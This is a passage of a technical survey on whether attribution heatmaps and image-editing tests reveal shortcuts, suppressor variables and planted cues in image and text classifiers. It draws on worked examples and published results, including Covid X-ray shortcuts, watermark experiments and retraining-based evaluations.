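*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a case with two sensors. The first picks up a brain signal mixed with a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat.

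A rule that uses only $x_2$ does no better than guessing. If $d$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of $x_1$ alone gives the right label 84% of the time. But $x_1 - x_2$ equals $y$ exactly, so the best model gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of −1.

For an example with $y = 1$ and $d = 2$, the features are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. They contribute 3 and −2 to the output of 1, so $x_2$ accounts for 40% of the absolute total. If a second model is trained on data without the noise in the first feature, then $x_1 = y$ in that data, and the model gives $x_2$ a weight of 0. On the same input, its contributions are 3 and 0. The share of $x_2$ therefore changes from 40% to 0% with the training design, although $x_2$ does not predict the label by itself in either design.

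This could also happen with images. If exposure varies from one chest X-ray to the next, a model might measure it in an empty corner and use that to correct the brightness of the lungs. A model trained on X-rays with a fixed exposure would not need the corner. Someone comparing the two sets of heatmaps might wrongly conclude that the first model had found a hospital marker there. The watermark in Clark and colleagues' balanced design may also be a suppressor, since a model could use it to recover the animal underneath.

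The size and sign of a weight don't show whether a feature is a suppressor. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel a positive weight twice as large as the informative channel's.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested many attribution methods on artificial 8 × 8-pixel images. The label affected blobs in the upper left and lower left corners, while a distractor unrelated to the label affected the upper left and upper right. Linear classifiers reached nearly perfect accuracy when the signal was strongest. Even so, LIME and two variants of LRP highlighted the upper right corner, where the label had no effect. LRP gave this corner much more importance than the lower left, which contained the label's signal without the distractor.

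The effect has a simple formula in the linear case. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied two features whose noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, where only the first feature depends on the label. The best classifier's weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

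so the second feature gets some weight whenever the noise is correlated. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all then give it importance. Clark and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 that extend the finding to non-linear settings.

### Telling a suppressor from a shortcut

Whether these heatmaps are wrong depends on what importance means. The model in the example does use $x_2$, so a map that highlights $x_2$ describes the model correctly. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is related to the label, because they argue that people assume this of any highlighted feature. They illustrate the risk with a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease better by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both. A doctor who sees that sex influenced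 the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

A researcher comparing training designs wants to measure whether a model uses a feature, but not every feature a model uses is a shortcut. Removing a shortcut can help a model on new data, whereas removing $x_2$ from the example would reduce the model's accuracy from 100% to 84%. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods that credit suppressors can't answer questions about confounding.

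Changing the input can also wrongly suggest that the suppressor indicates the class. If $y = 1$ and $d = 0$, the output is 1. Raising $x_2$ to 2 changes the output to −1, so the model switches class. The old horse classifier also switched class when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the copyright tag onto a car. The smallest edit that brings a model to the point of switching, called a counterfactual explanation, also involves the suppressor. From the input (3, 2), the nearest such point is (2.5, 2.5), so both features change by 0.5.

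To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can train a small classifier on only the highlighted region of the training images. It would beat guessing with the copyright tag, but not with the corner that shows only exposure. Two cues can be informative only in combination, so the researcher should also jointly test regions that are bright in the same maps.

Some attribution methods use the training data to compute their scores. The linear activation pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed, is the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example, the output equals $y$, so the covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In Wilming and colleagues' artificial pictures, this method and a version for neural networks, PatternNet, came closest to the true signal. A drawback for comparing designs is that the covariance also highlights features that vary with the output but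 that the model does not use. If a third feature, $x_3 = y$, is added to the data without changing the model, the model gives $x_3$ no weight, yet the covariance between $x_3$ and the output is 1.

### Cues without a location

A heatmap can only distribute importance over places, so it represents properties of the whole picture poorly. Suppose a model's output is the average brightness of a picture's $n$ pixels. The gradient is $1/n$ at every pixel, so the gradient map is uniform and every region has a region share of 1. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives pixel $i$ a score of $x_i/n$, which makes the map a faint copy of the picture. A reader might take the bright outline of a dog in this map as evidence that the model recognises dogs. In their lightness experiment, Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing colour channels instead of regions, but that requires suspecting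 beforehand that the model uses lightness.

A blurred background has a location, but the blur adds no object for a reader to notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared this kind of cue with visible ones in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class, such as hands of children before puberty.

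They first checked that the models had learned the cue, by adding it to pictures that a model had not assigned to the chosen class. If more than 85% of these pictures switched to that class, they counted the model as reliant on the cue. Their normal models switched on fewer than 10% for every cue. They trained five models of each kind with different seeds, then made three comparisons using SSIM:

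- **Known cue:** the reliant model's map of a picture with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score means that the method displays the cue.
- **Cause for concern:** the reliant and normal models' maps of a picture without the cue. A high score means that a person who never sees the cue gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** the reliant and normal models' maps of a picture with the cue. A high score means that a normal model looks as if it relied on the cue.

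The table gives the results for bone age, first for the tag and then for the blur.

| Method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.21 | 0.37, 0.28 | 0.51, 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.20 | 0.39, 0.29 | 0.55, 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.19 | 0.35, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.51 |

Across the three data sets, the known-cue scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a visible cue that the researcher already suspects, but that they work poorly for the blur even when the researcher suspects it. The size of the gap is uncertain because another appendix table, apparently of the same comparison, gives blur scores of 0.49 to 0.92.

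The false alarms are a serious problem for comparing designs. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal models' maps of tagged pictures with the ideal map. On the dog photographs, the normal models' gradient maps scored 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.71 of the models that relied on the tag. For bone age, the reliant models scored higher, as they should, with 0.65 against 0.56 for normal models. These results fit Clark and colleagues' finding that a watermark shows up in the maps whether or not it predicts the class.

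The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0.37 is low by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb, which treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues nonetheless read the scores as evidence that the maps don't reveal a model's reliance on the cue when the cue is absent from the picture. Like Tinauer and colleagues' Alzheimer's study, theirs doesn't report a comparison between two models of the same design with different seeds, so the difference between the maps could be due to chance.

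*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues. It evaluates these methods by comparing explanations from models that rely on a cue with those from models that don't.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, people who saw no explanation gave it a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the experimenters had warned them about such cues. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user names in advance.

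### Models that have to use one cue

In most experiments with planted cues, a model could in principle succeed without using the cue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to Yang and Kim's scene classifiers in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* A dog that appears in only one kind of scene is informative, but a model can identify the scene from the background alone, so a low score for the dog might be correct.

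Zhou and colleagues took photographs of easily confused bird species, two species at a time, and assigned the labels at random so that the bird in a picture could not predict its label. They then altered part of every positively labeled picture by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A model that classifies new pictures of this kind well must be using the alteration, so a heatmap should place nearly all the importance inside the altered area.

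In one experiment, 70 of 100 ResNet-34 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. When applied to these 70, none of five explanation methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put nearly all the importance in the right area. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its importance inside areas that covered 40% of the picture. This gives a region share of about 1.7, when the correct value would be close to 2.5.

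How well a method worked also depended on the type of alteration. A network must have relied more on the alteration as its accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP's maps of the watermark showed a consistent rise in importance. SHAP also gave larger watermarks more importance than smaller ones, even though the networks depended on both. In another series, Zhou and colleagues kept between 50% and 100% of the original labels. The birds became more useful for classification as more labels were kept, so the importance of the altered area could fall. SHAP clearly showed this decline for watermarks, but no method showed it for the other alterations.

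These experiments need a cue that occupies only part of the picture, because any map would place 100% of its importance in the right area if the cue covered everything. The experiments therefore test whether maps can locate a blurred or darkened patch, which is easier than revealing a change in the lightness of the whole picture.

### Cues that matter by their absence

A network that learns "watermark means positive" also has to classify pictures without a watermark. Zhou and colleagues found that the maps often showed the watermark's presence better than its absence. They suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs "negative" by default otherwise. LIME can hide an existing watermark but can't easily add a missing one.

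Methods that multiply by the pixel's value can completely miss a feature when the classifier relies on its absence. Let $m$ be the brightness of a corner that is black ($m = 0$) unless it contains a watermark ($m = 1$), and let the score for "cat" be $1 - m$. On a picture without the watermark, the score is 1 entirely because the corner is empty. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies by $m - 0 = 0$, so it gives the corner no importance. Covering the corner with a black box doesn't change the score either. The plain gradient is −1, which shows that the corner matters.

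If positive pictures have a watermark at the top edge and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative picture by its empty top edge. A heatmap that highlights that edge may therefore be correct. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues count every area where a cue could have appeared, and a researcher who measures the share of a heatmap in each region can do the same.

### Redundant cues

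If a picture contains two copies of a tag and the model needs only one, occlusion with a box that fits one tag gives both a score of zero, because the other tag is always visible. Shapley values give each tag half the credit, which makes each look less important than a single tag would.

Redundancy also makes maps vary between training runs. If two features are both equal to the label, a linear model can give them weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2, and predict perfectly each time. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such closely correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the proof was checked with the Lean proof assistant. If one of two equally good models relies more on the first feature and the other relies more on the second, a faithful ranking has to order the features differently for each model. A stable ranking has to be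 the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features unranked.

A researcher comparing designs can treat redundant regions as a group, which gives up completeness. Covering both tags together shows how much the model depends on them, and the group's total importance should vary less between seeds than either tag's share of it.

### Shortcut tokens in text

Cues that work only in combination are easy to plant in text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes such an experiment with BERT and film reviews labelled positive or negative. The experimenters inserted two invented tokens, "zeroa" and "onea", into some of the training texts. When both appeared, their order determined the label. When only one appeared, the text kept its original label, so neither token indicated the label by itself.

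The trained model correctly classified every test text that contained both tokens, while a model trained on the original reviews did no better than chance on those texts. The first model must therefore have been using the two tokens, so they should be at the top of any importance ranking. The table shows the proportion of top places they took.

| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 1.00 |
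| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 |

The best and worst methods both start from the same gradient, a list of hundreds of numbers for each token, but reduce it to one score in different ways. The best method takes the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, so they can't cancel each other out. The worst multiplies each number by the corresponding input value and adds the products. Positive and negative products can then cancel, which may be why this method did so badly here.

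Filippova and Ebert report that single-token shortcuts were easy to find, and that the best method changed with the model and the data. Changing the token that LIME uses to hide words could also noticeably change the result. The simple gradient's perfect score is therefore a reason to try it on BERT classifiers, but not evidence that it is the best choice for every network. Even a method with a perfect score may not show that token order matters, because a map that highlights both tokens looks the same whichever comes first, although the two orders lead to opposite answers.

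Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which some researchers use directly as a heatmap. The weights determine how much each word counts when a network combines the representations of all the words in a text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

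In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. These articles made up 4.1% of the words and received an average of 15.9% of the attention over 11 training runs, but the standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points. In one run, attention clearly singled out the right articles, but this pattern did not persist when Zhou and colleagues retrained the network. Someone who trained the network only once could therefore have drawn almost any conclusion about attention.

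Methods also disagree when no cue has been planted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When methods disagree, at least one map is a poor guide to the question at hand, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several methods can miss the same feature, such as the empty corner.

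### A limit on what the scores can guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what attribution scores can reliably show about how a model responds to small changes in a given input, such as whether its output changes when a watermark pixel gets slightly brighter or darker.

The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. The method must also be linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes a continuous range of input values and a baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image usually does. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere,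 as neural networks of moderate size are.

Now suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, such as "insensitive to this pixel" and "sensitive to it". Let the specificity be the worst-case probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and the sensitivity the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Under these assumptions,

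$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5 each, so no procedure based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue for Integrated Gradients, shows why. At $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1 for both this function and $x/2$, even though small changes in $x$ affect only $x/2$ at that point. With a single feature, every complete method has this problem, because the score must equal the function's total change from the baseline, whatever happens in between. The proof extends the idea by constructing, for any behaviour near the input and any score, a model that has both.

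The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which can always distinguish sensitive from insensitive models if the changes are small enough. Because the theorem requires success on every model in the class, it also leaves open whether the scores are informative for the models that training produces. It deals with one input at a time, so it does not directly cover region shares averaged over many pictures.

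Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice by training ten networks on each of eight data sets. They checked whether the scores could identify the features a network was most sensitive to, and whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing. However, the image tests treated single pixels as features, and predicting a network's response to one pixel is a much finer-grained task than determining whether it relies on a watermark.

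An alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose a model's output can never change by more than its input does, and a researcher wants to detect output changes of more than 0.01 when one feature varies by up to 0.05. Each randomly chosen query then has at least a 0.4 probability of detecting such a change if the model is sensitive to the feature, so five queries detect it at least 92% of the time. If ten pixels can vary independently, the number of queries rises to about 20,000. A researcher who already suspects a particular watermark doesn't need to search these combinations, because they can add or remove the whole watermark at once.

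## Checking the inference by changing the images

Suppose the heatmaps suggest that one training design taught a model to use a watermark and another did not. Adding the watermark to test images or removing it should then affect the two models' outputs differently. A researcher can check this without relying on any attribution method.

### Adding, removing and moving a cue

The researcher can add the cue to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, or move it. Adding and removing can give different results. Suppose a model answers "dog" whenever it detects either a dog's face or a watermark. Removing the watermark from a dog picture doesn't change the answer, because the face is still there, but adding the watermark to a cat picture changes the answer to "dog". Someone who tried only removal would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the watermark.

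Moving the cue shows how specific the learned rule is. If a white square changes the output only when it is in the top left corner, the model has learned something about that corner and not about squares in general.

The researcher can also break the link between the cue and the label. The cue can appear equally often in both classes, as in Clark and colleagues' balanced test pictures, or only in the wrong class. With two classes of equal size, a rule that uses only the cue scores 50% in the first case and 0% in the second. This test needs no image editing if enough natural pictures break the link.

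A planted cue is the easiest to edit exactly. Clark and colleagues inverted each picture, multiplied it by a greyscale watermark and inverted the result. The same formula can add the watermark to any test picture, so the marked and unmarked versions differ only in the watermark. There is no such formula for adding or removing a natural cue, such as grass behind a cow, and any edit will change other things too.

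Researchers need to test every image edit on models from every training design, because a model that never learned a cue may still react to it as an unfamiliar object. Accuracy and the share of images whose predicted class changes are the easiest results to compare. Raw scores are more sensitive because they can shift without changing the predicted class, but their scale can differ between models.

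### A marker in the corner

*Introduction to Computer Vision* trains a network to tell cats from automobiles, using 300 pictures per class. It then trains a second network after adding a white 5 × 5 pixel marker to the top left corner of every automobile picture.

| Training design | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on marked images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 86.5% | 83.5% | −3.0 points |
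| Marker on every automobile | 63.0% | 98.0% | +35.0 points |

The difference between the two changes is 35.0 − (−3.0) = 38.0 points, which shows without a heatmap that the second network relies on the marker. Subtracting the first network's change removes the effect the marker has even on a model that never learned to use it.

The 38-point difference probably understates the effect on single pictures. The marked test set almost certainly has markers only on automobiles, because a network that treats the marker as a sign of an automobile could hardly reach 98.0% if the cats had markers too. If the classes are equally large, the whole change comes from half of the pictures, so the first network's accuracy on automobiles fell by 6 points and the second's rose by 70, a difference of 76 points.

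The heatmaps show where the shortcut is. On marked images, the second network's highest importance fell inside the marker in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps, though the marker covers only 2.4% of the picture. The maps would have led a researcher who knew nothing about the marker to the right corner, and the researcher could then have designed the edit. In the textbook's own table, accuracy distinguishes a real signal from a shortcut as soon as some test pictures lack the marker, although the textbook concludes that accuracy alone can't do this. Accuracy fails when every test set contains the shortcut, which is when a hint from a heatmap is most useful.

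The first network's maps never peaked inside the marker, although a white square is visually salient. This doesn't contradict the findings of Clark and colleagues, who used other attribution methods and measured a region's average importance. A region can have a high average without containing the highest point.

On clean images, the second network's maps still peaked in the empty corner 56% of the time with the gradient and 92% with Grad-CAM. A peak there can be correct, because for that network a missing marker is evidence of a cat. The textbook gives this result as a reason to trust Grad-CAM more when the cue is absent from the image. The result is weak evidence for that preference, because only one network was trained per design.

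### How edits mislead

To remove a cue, the researcher must replace it with something. Covering the watermark with a black box removes the cue but adds a shape the model may never have seen in training. The model's output can then change because the image is unusual rather than because the watermark is gone. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), deleting pixels, blurring them and filling them with the average colour can all cause this problem.

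Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much it matters what replaces the removed parts of an image. Their classifier, a vision transformer, sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches of each scan in the heatmap's order of importance, recorded the model's confidence after each step, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A lower area means confidence fell faster, as it should if the map ranks the patches well. The table shows some of their results for four replacements. Black and white are values far outside the range of any test scan. Attention masking makes the model skip the patch.

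| Order of removal | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every order gives nearly the same result, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, does slightly worse than chance. The black patches apparently ruin the model's confidence wherever they are. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat the random order. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that switching to masking also changes which method comes first, but the top two methods' confidence intervals overlap in every column. The more serious finding is that black patches hide the methods' advantage over random removal. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans,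 so the figures may differ for a more accurate one.

Results in other recent work can also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *MambaLIFT* (2026) introduces an attribution method that beats an LRP-type rival when the replacement is the average colour, but does not consistently beat it when the replacement is a blur. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one arbitrary choice, but it can hide differences between the three scores, and all three replacements may be unfamiliar to the model.

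Unfamiliar edits are a particular problem when comparing training designs, because some designs may make models more tolerant of damage. A model trained on noisy or partly covered pictures will react less to a grey box. One remedy is to make the same edit in a random region of equal size and subtract its effect. Suppose covering the watermark lowers the dog probability by 0.30 in the confounded model and 0.12 in the balanced one. If covering a random region lowers it by 0.20 and 0.10 respectively, only 0.10 and 0.02 of the drops are specific to the watermark.

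### Replacing artifacts with genuine pixels

The best replacement is whatever the picture would have contained without the cue. For face morphs, this picture exists, because the software that makes a morph starts from genuine portraits and aligns them. Seibold and colleagues used these aligned portraits in their later work on focused LRP. A black patch would have been a poor choice, since the detector had learned only to tell morphs from genuine faces and might classify a damaged face either way. Their procedure has four steps:

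1. Mark the most relevant pixels of the morph, for example the top 1%, according to one attribution method.
2. Widen the marked area slightly, so that the next step does not leave any of these pixels partly in place.
3. Blur the edge of the area to avoid a visible seam.
4. Blend in the same area from the aligned genuine portrait, and run the detector again.

If the marked pixels contain the traces that the detector uses, replacing them should make it less likely to call the picture a morph. Seibold and colleagues increased the share of replaced pixels step by step and compared three methods of choosing them, using morphs that the detector had caught. Replacing the pixels chosen by the gradient changed the detector's decisions most, followed by focused LRP and then ordinary LRP.

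Seibold and colleagues also recorded the activity of the 49 units from which focused LRP starts its backward pass. Replacing the pixels selected by focused LRP reduced this activity the most, and replacing those selected by the gradient reduced it the least. They infer that the gradient finds the pixels that most easily change the decision, while focused LRP finds the traces of morphing. However, this measure favours focused LRP because it uses the units that method starts from. They also compared the three methods only with each other, and not with a random choice of pixels, which would have shown how much any replacement with genuine skin changes the decision.

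Researchers can remove a planted watermark perfectly by restoring the original photograph, and they can use software to replace a natural cue with a plausible substitute. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the highlighted pixels so that they fit the classifier's second-choice class, then checks whether the classifier switches to that class. This keeps the picture realistic, but it adds evidence for another class as well as removing evidence for the first. In some tasks, the generator would also add the cue under study.

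### File formats in a detector of AI images

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector of AI-generated photographs from 169,751 customers' photographs from an online marketplace, stored as WebP files, and 16,776 synthetic ones, stored as JPEGs. The detector scored 0.9999 on held-out products, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits tasks where one class is rare. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.09. When they converted the synthetic test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, because the detector had relied largely on the file format.

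Compression affects the whole picture, so a heatmap has no particular place to highlight. Changing the format tests for the cue directly.

In their first fix, the researchers converted only the synthetic training images to WebP. The retrained detector did well on converted files but gave the typical synthetic image in its original format a 0.0004 probability of being synthetic, because it had learned to recognise the conversion. In their second fix, they put both classes through the same final conversion and removed 44 hand-designed measurements of fine pixel statistics, which are sensitive to compression. To separate the effects of these two changes, they trained three detectors for each combination and tested them all on files in their original formats.

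| Training images converted | With the 44 measurements | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.680 | 0.716 |
| Both classes | 0.892 | 0.857 |

Converting both classes raised the score by 0.176 on average. Removing the measurements made no difference on average. Removing them helped slightly when only the synthetic images had been converted and hurt slightly when both classes had been.

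Kuturin and colleagues then took 3,000 test images and gave each one eight different compression histories. After the first repair, 59% of the images crossed the detector's decision threshold under at least one history, compared with 33% for the best design in the table. That design relied less on compression but still relied on it, which would not have been clear from its high score alone.

### The centre of the image as a rival

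Kuturin and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps could locate AI edits in real photographs. They used 368 edited photographs, each with a mask of the region that the editing tool was meant to change. They compared attribution methods with three controls that don't use the detector: random scores, a blob in the centre of the image and an edge filter.

The next table covers 200 of the edited photographs and the best detector. The first column shows how much more the detector's score fell when blurring followed the map's order rather than a random order. Pixel precision measures how well the map's scores separate pixels inside the mask from those outside. The last column gives the share of maps whose highest point lay inside the mask.

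| Map | Extra fall in score | Pixel precision | Peak inside mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 | 60.5% |
| Combination of three region-based maps | 0.155 | 0.466 | 44.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 | 17.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.112 | 9.8% |
| Centre of the image | 0.037 | 0.462 | 56.0% |
| Edge filter | 0.015 | 0.380 | 65.0% |
| Random | 0 | 0.170 | 7.5% |

The centre blob nearly ties with the best attribution method on pixel precision, and the edge filter has the most peaks inside the mask. Both succeed because people and software tend to edit prominent objects near the middle. A heatmap that covers the edited object is therefore weak evidence that the detector used the edit. In the blurring test, neither control is distinguishable from random. Twelve of the 15 attribution methods do better than random in that test, but Grad-CAM does not.

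The masks are also imprecise. In the 183 photographs where a tool inserted an object, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask. The blurring test is biased toward occlusion, which also computes its map by blurring patches.

On the detector from the first repair, no attribution method beat the random map, because that detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real and its score could not fall much. A method can therefore pass the test on one training design and fail on another, so validating it on the balanced models doesn't show that it works equally well on the confounded ones.

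With that first detector, the region-based methods also went from worse than random to better than random when the replacement changed from blur to the average colour. This reversal may be noise, because every interval included zero and a few photographs dominated the averages.

### Retraining without the highlighted pixels

Another way to avoid the problem of unfamiliar edits is to train a new model on the edited pictures. The ROAR ("remove and retrain") method computes a heatmap for every picture, removes the highest-scoring pixels, and trains a new model on what is left. It trains a second new model on pictures with the same number of pixels removed at random. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, the first model should be less accurate than the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this one of the more defensible tests but notes that it takes a lot of computation, since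 every share of removed pixels requires a full training run.

The original ROAR experiments found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the test itself is responsible for much of this poor performance. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves the pixels with negative scores, and these pixels can reveal the class.

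For example, suppose wheels are visible in 60 truck pictures and 40 car pictures, and the model uses wheels as evidence for "truck" and against "car". The test erases the wheels from the trucks, where their heatmap scores are high, and leaves them on the cars, where their scores are negative. Wheels then appear only in car pictures, so a new model trained on the edited pictures can use them to recognise cars. Because the new model stays accurate, the heatmaps look poor, even though they described the first model correctly.

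One remedy is to remove pixels by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest, and check how well a model can still learn. They also retrain only the last layer of the existing model, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining when done with a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training passes.

On three small data sets, Integrated Gradients ranked first whenever Cai and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pixels, while under ROAR its rank varied and it did worse than random removal. They see this as support for their version of the test, because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to rank first. That argument is partly circular, since they are judging the test by whether their favoured method does well. On a larger transformer network, Integrated Gradients did no better than random even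 in their version.

Researchers continue to use ROAR. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half of the pixels chosen by its method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, lower than for any rival method. A method that rarely gives important pixels negative scores would have an advantage in such a ranking, whatever its other merits.

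Retraining has a more basic limitation for comparing training designs, because any model trained without a suspected cue can learn features that the original did not use. The new model's accuracy therefore doesn't show which features the original relied on. Editing the test images tests the original model directly. Cai and colleagues' last-layer version of retraining falls between the two because it keeps most of the original network.

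### Chest X-rays of Covid patients

In an influential early study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined heatmaps, edited images and data from other hospitals. Many research groups reported networks that year that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. They had usually taken the positive and negative images from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this design with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They also trained networks on a second data set, in which both classes came from the same region of Spain.

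Each network did well on new images from its own data set but much worse on images from the other, where the networks trained on the first set lost half of their predictive performance. Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive image did not help, so DeGrave and colleagues considered shortcuts the best explanation.

Heatmaps from a variant of Integrated Gradients suggested which shortcuts the network was using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image borders and, frequently, the laterality markers, which are letters that identify the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of Covid rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for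 the positive one.

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. In another test, they moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. This raised the odds about 700-fold, more than nearly all random patches did.

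The random patches show that the effect was specific to the markers and shoulders and did not come from pasting itself. But the p-values apply only to the choice of patch within particular images. Measuring how often the effect occurs across patients or retrained networks would require repeating the swap on many pairs.

DeGrave and colleagues also explain that testing on other hospitals' data is not enough, because some shortcuts work there too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets, and patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both. A network that used such cues could keep part of its accuracy at a new hospital without detecting the disease. So although a drop in accuracy on outside data is evidence of a problem, stable accuracy doesn't rule one out.

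*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a later check of the data sets themselves, using networks that each recognise a single kind of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative images, the data set contains that shortcut. Such shortcuts were present in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This check shows whether a cue predicts the label, not whether a diagnostic model uses it, and it covers only the shortcuts that a network has been trained to recognise.

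### Noise in the object or the background

An edit can also target a whole class of regions. In 2022, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared training methods by adding random noise either to the object in a picture or to its background. They used about 5,000 test pictures in ten categories, with hand-drawn outlines of every object. If $a_{\text{fg}}$ is a model's accuracy with noise in the foreground, $a_{\text{bg}}$ its accuracy with noise in the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two, its relative foreground sensitivity is

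$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

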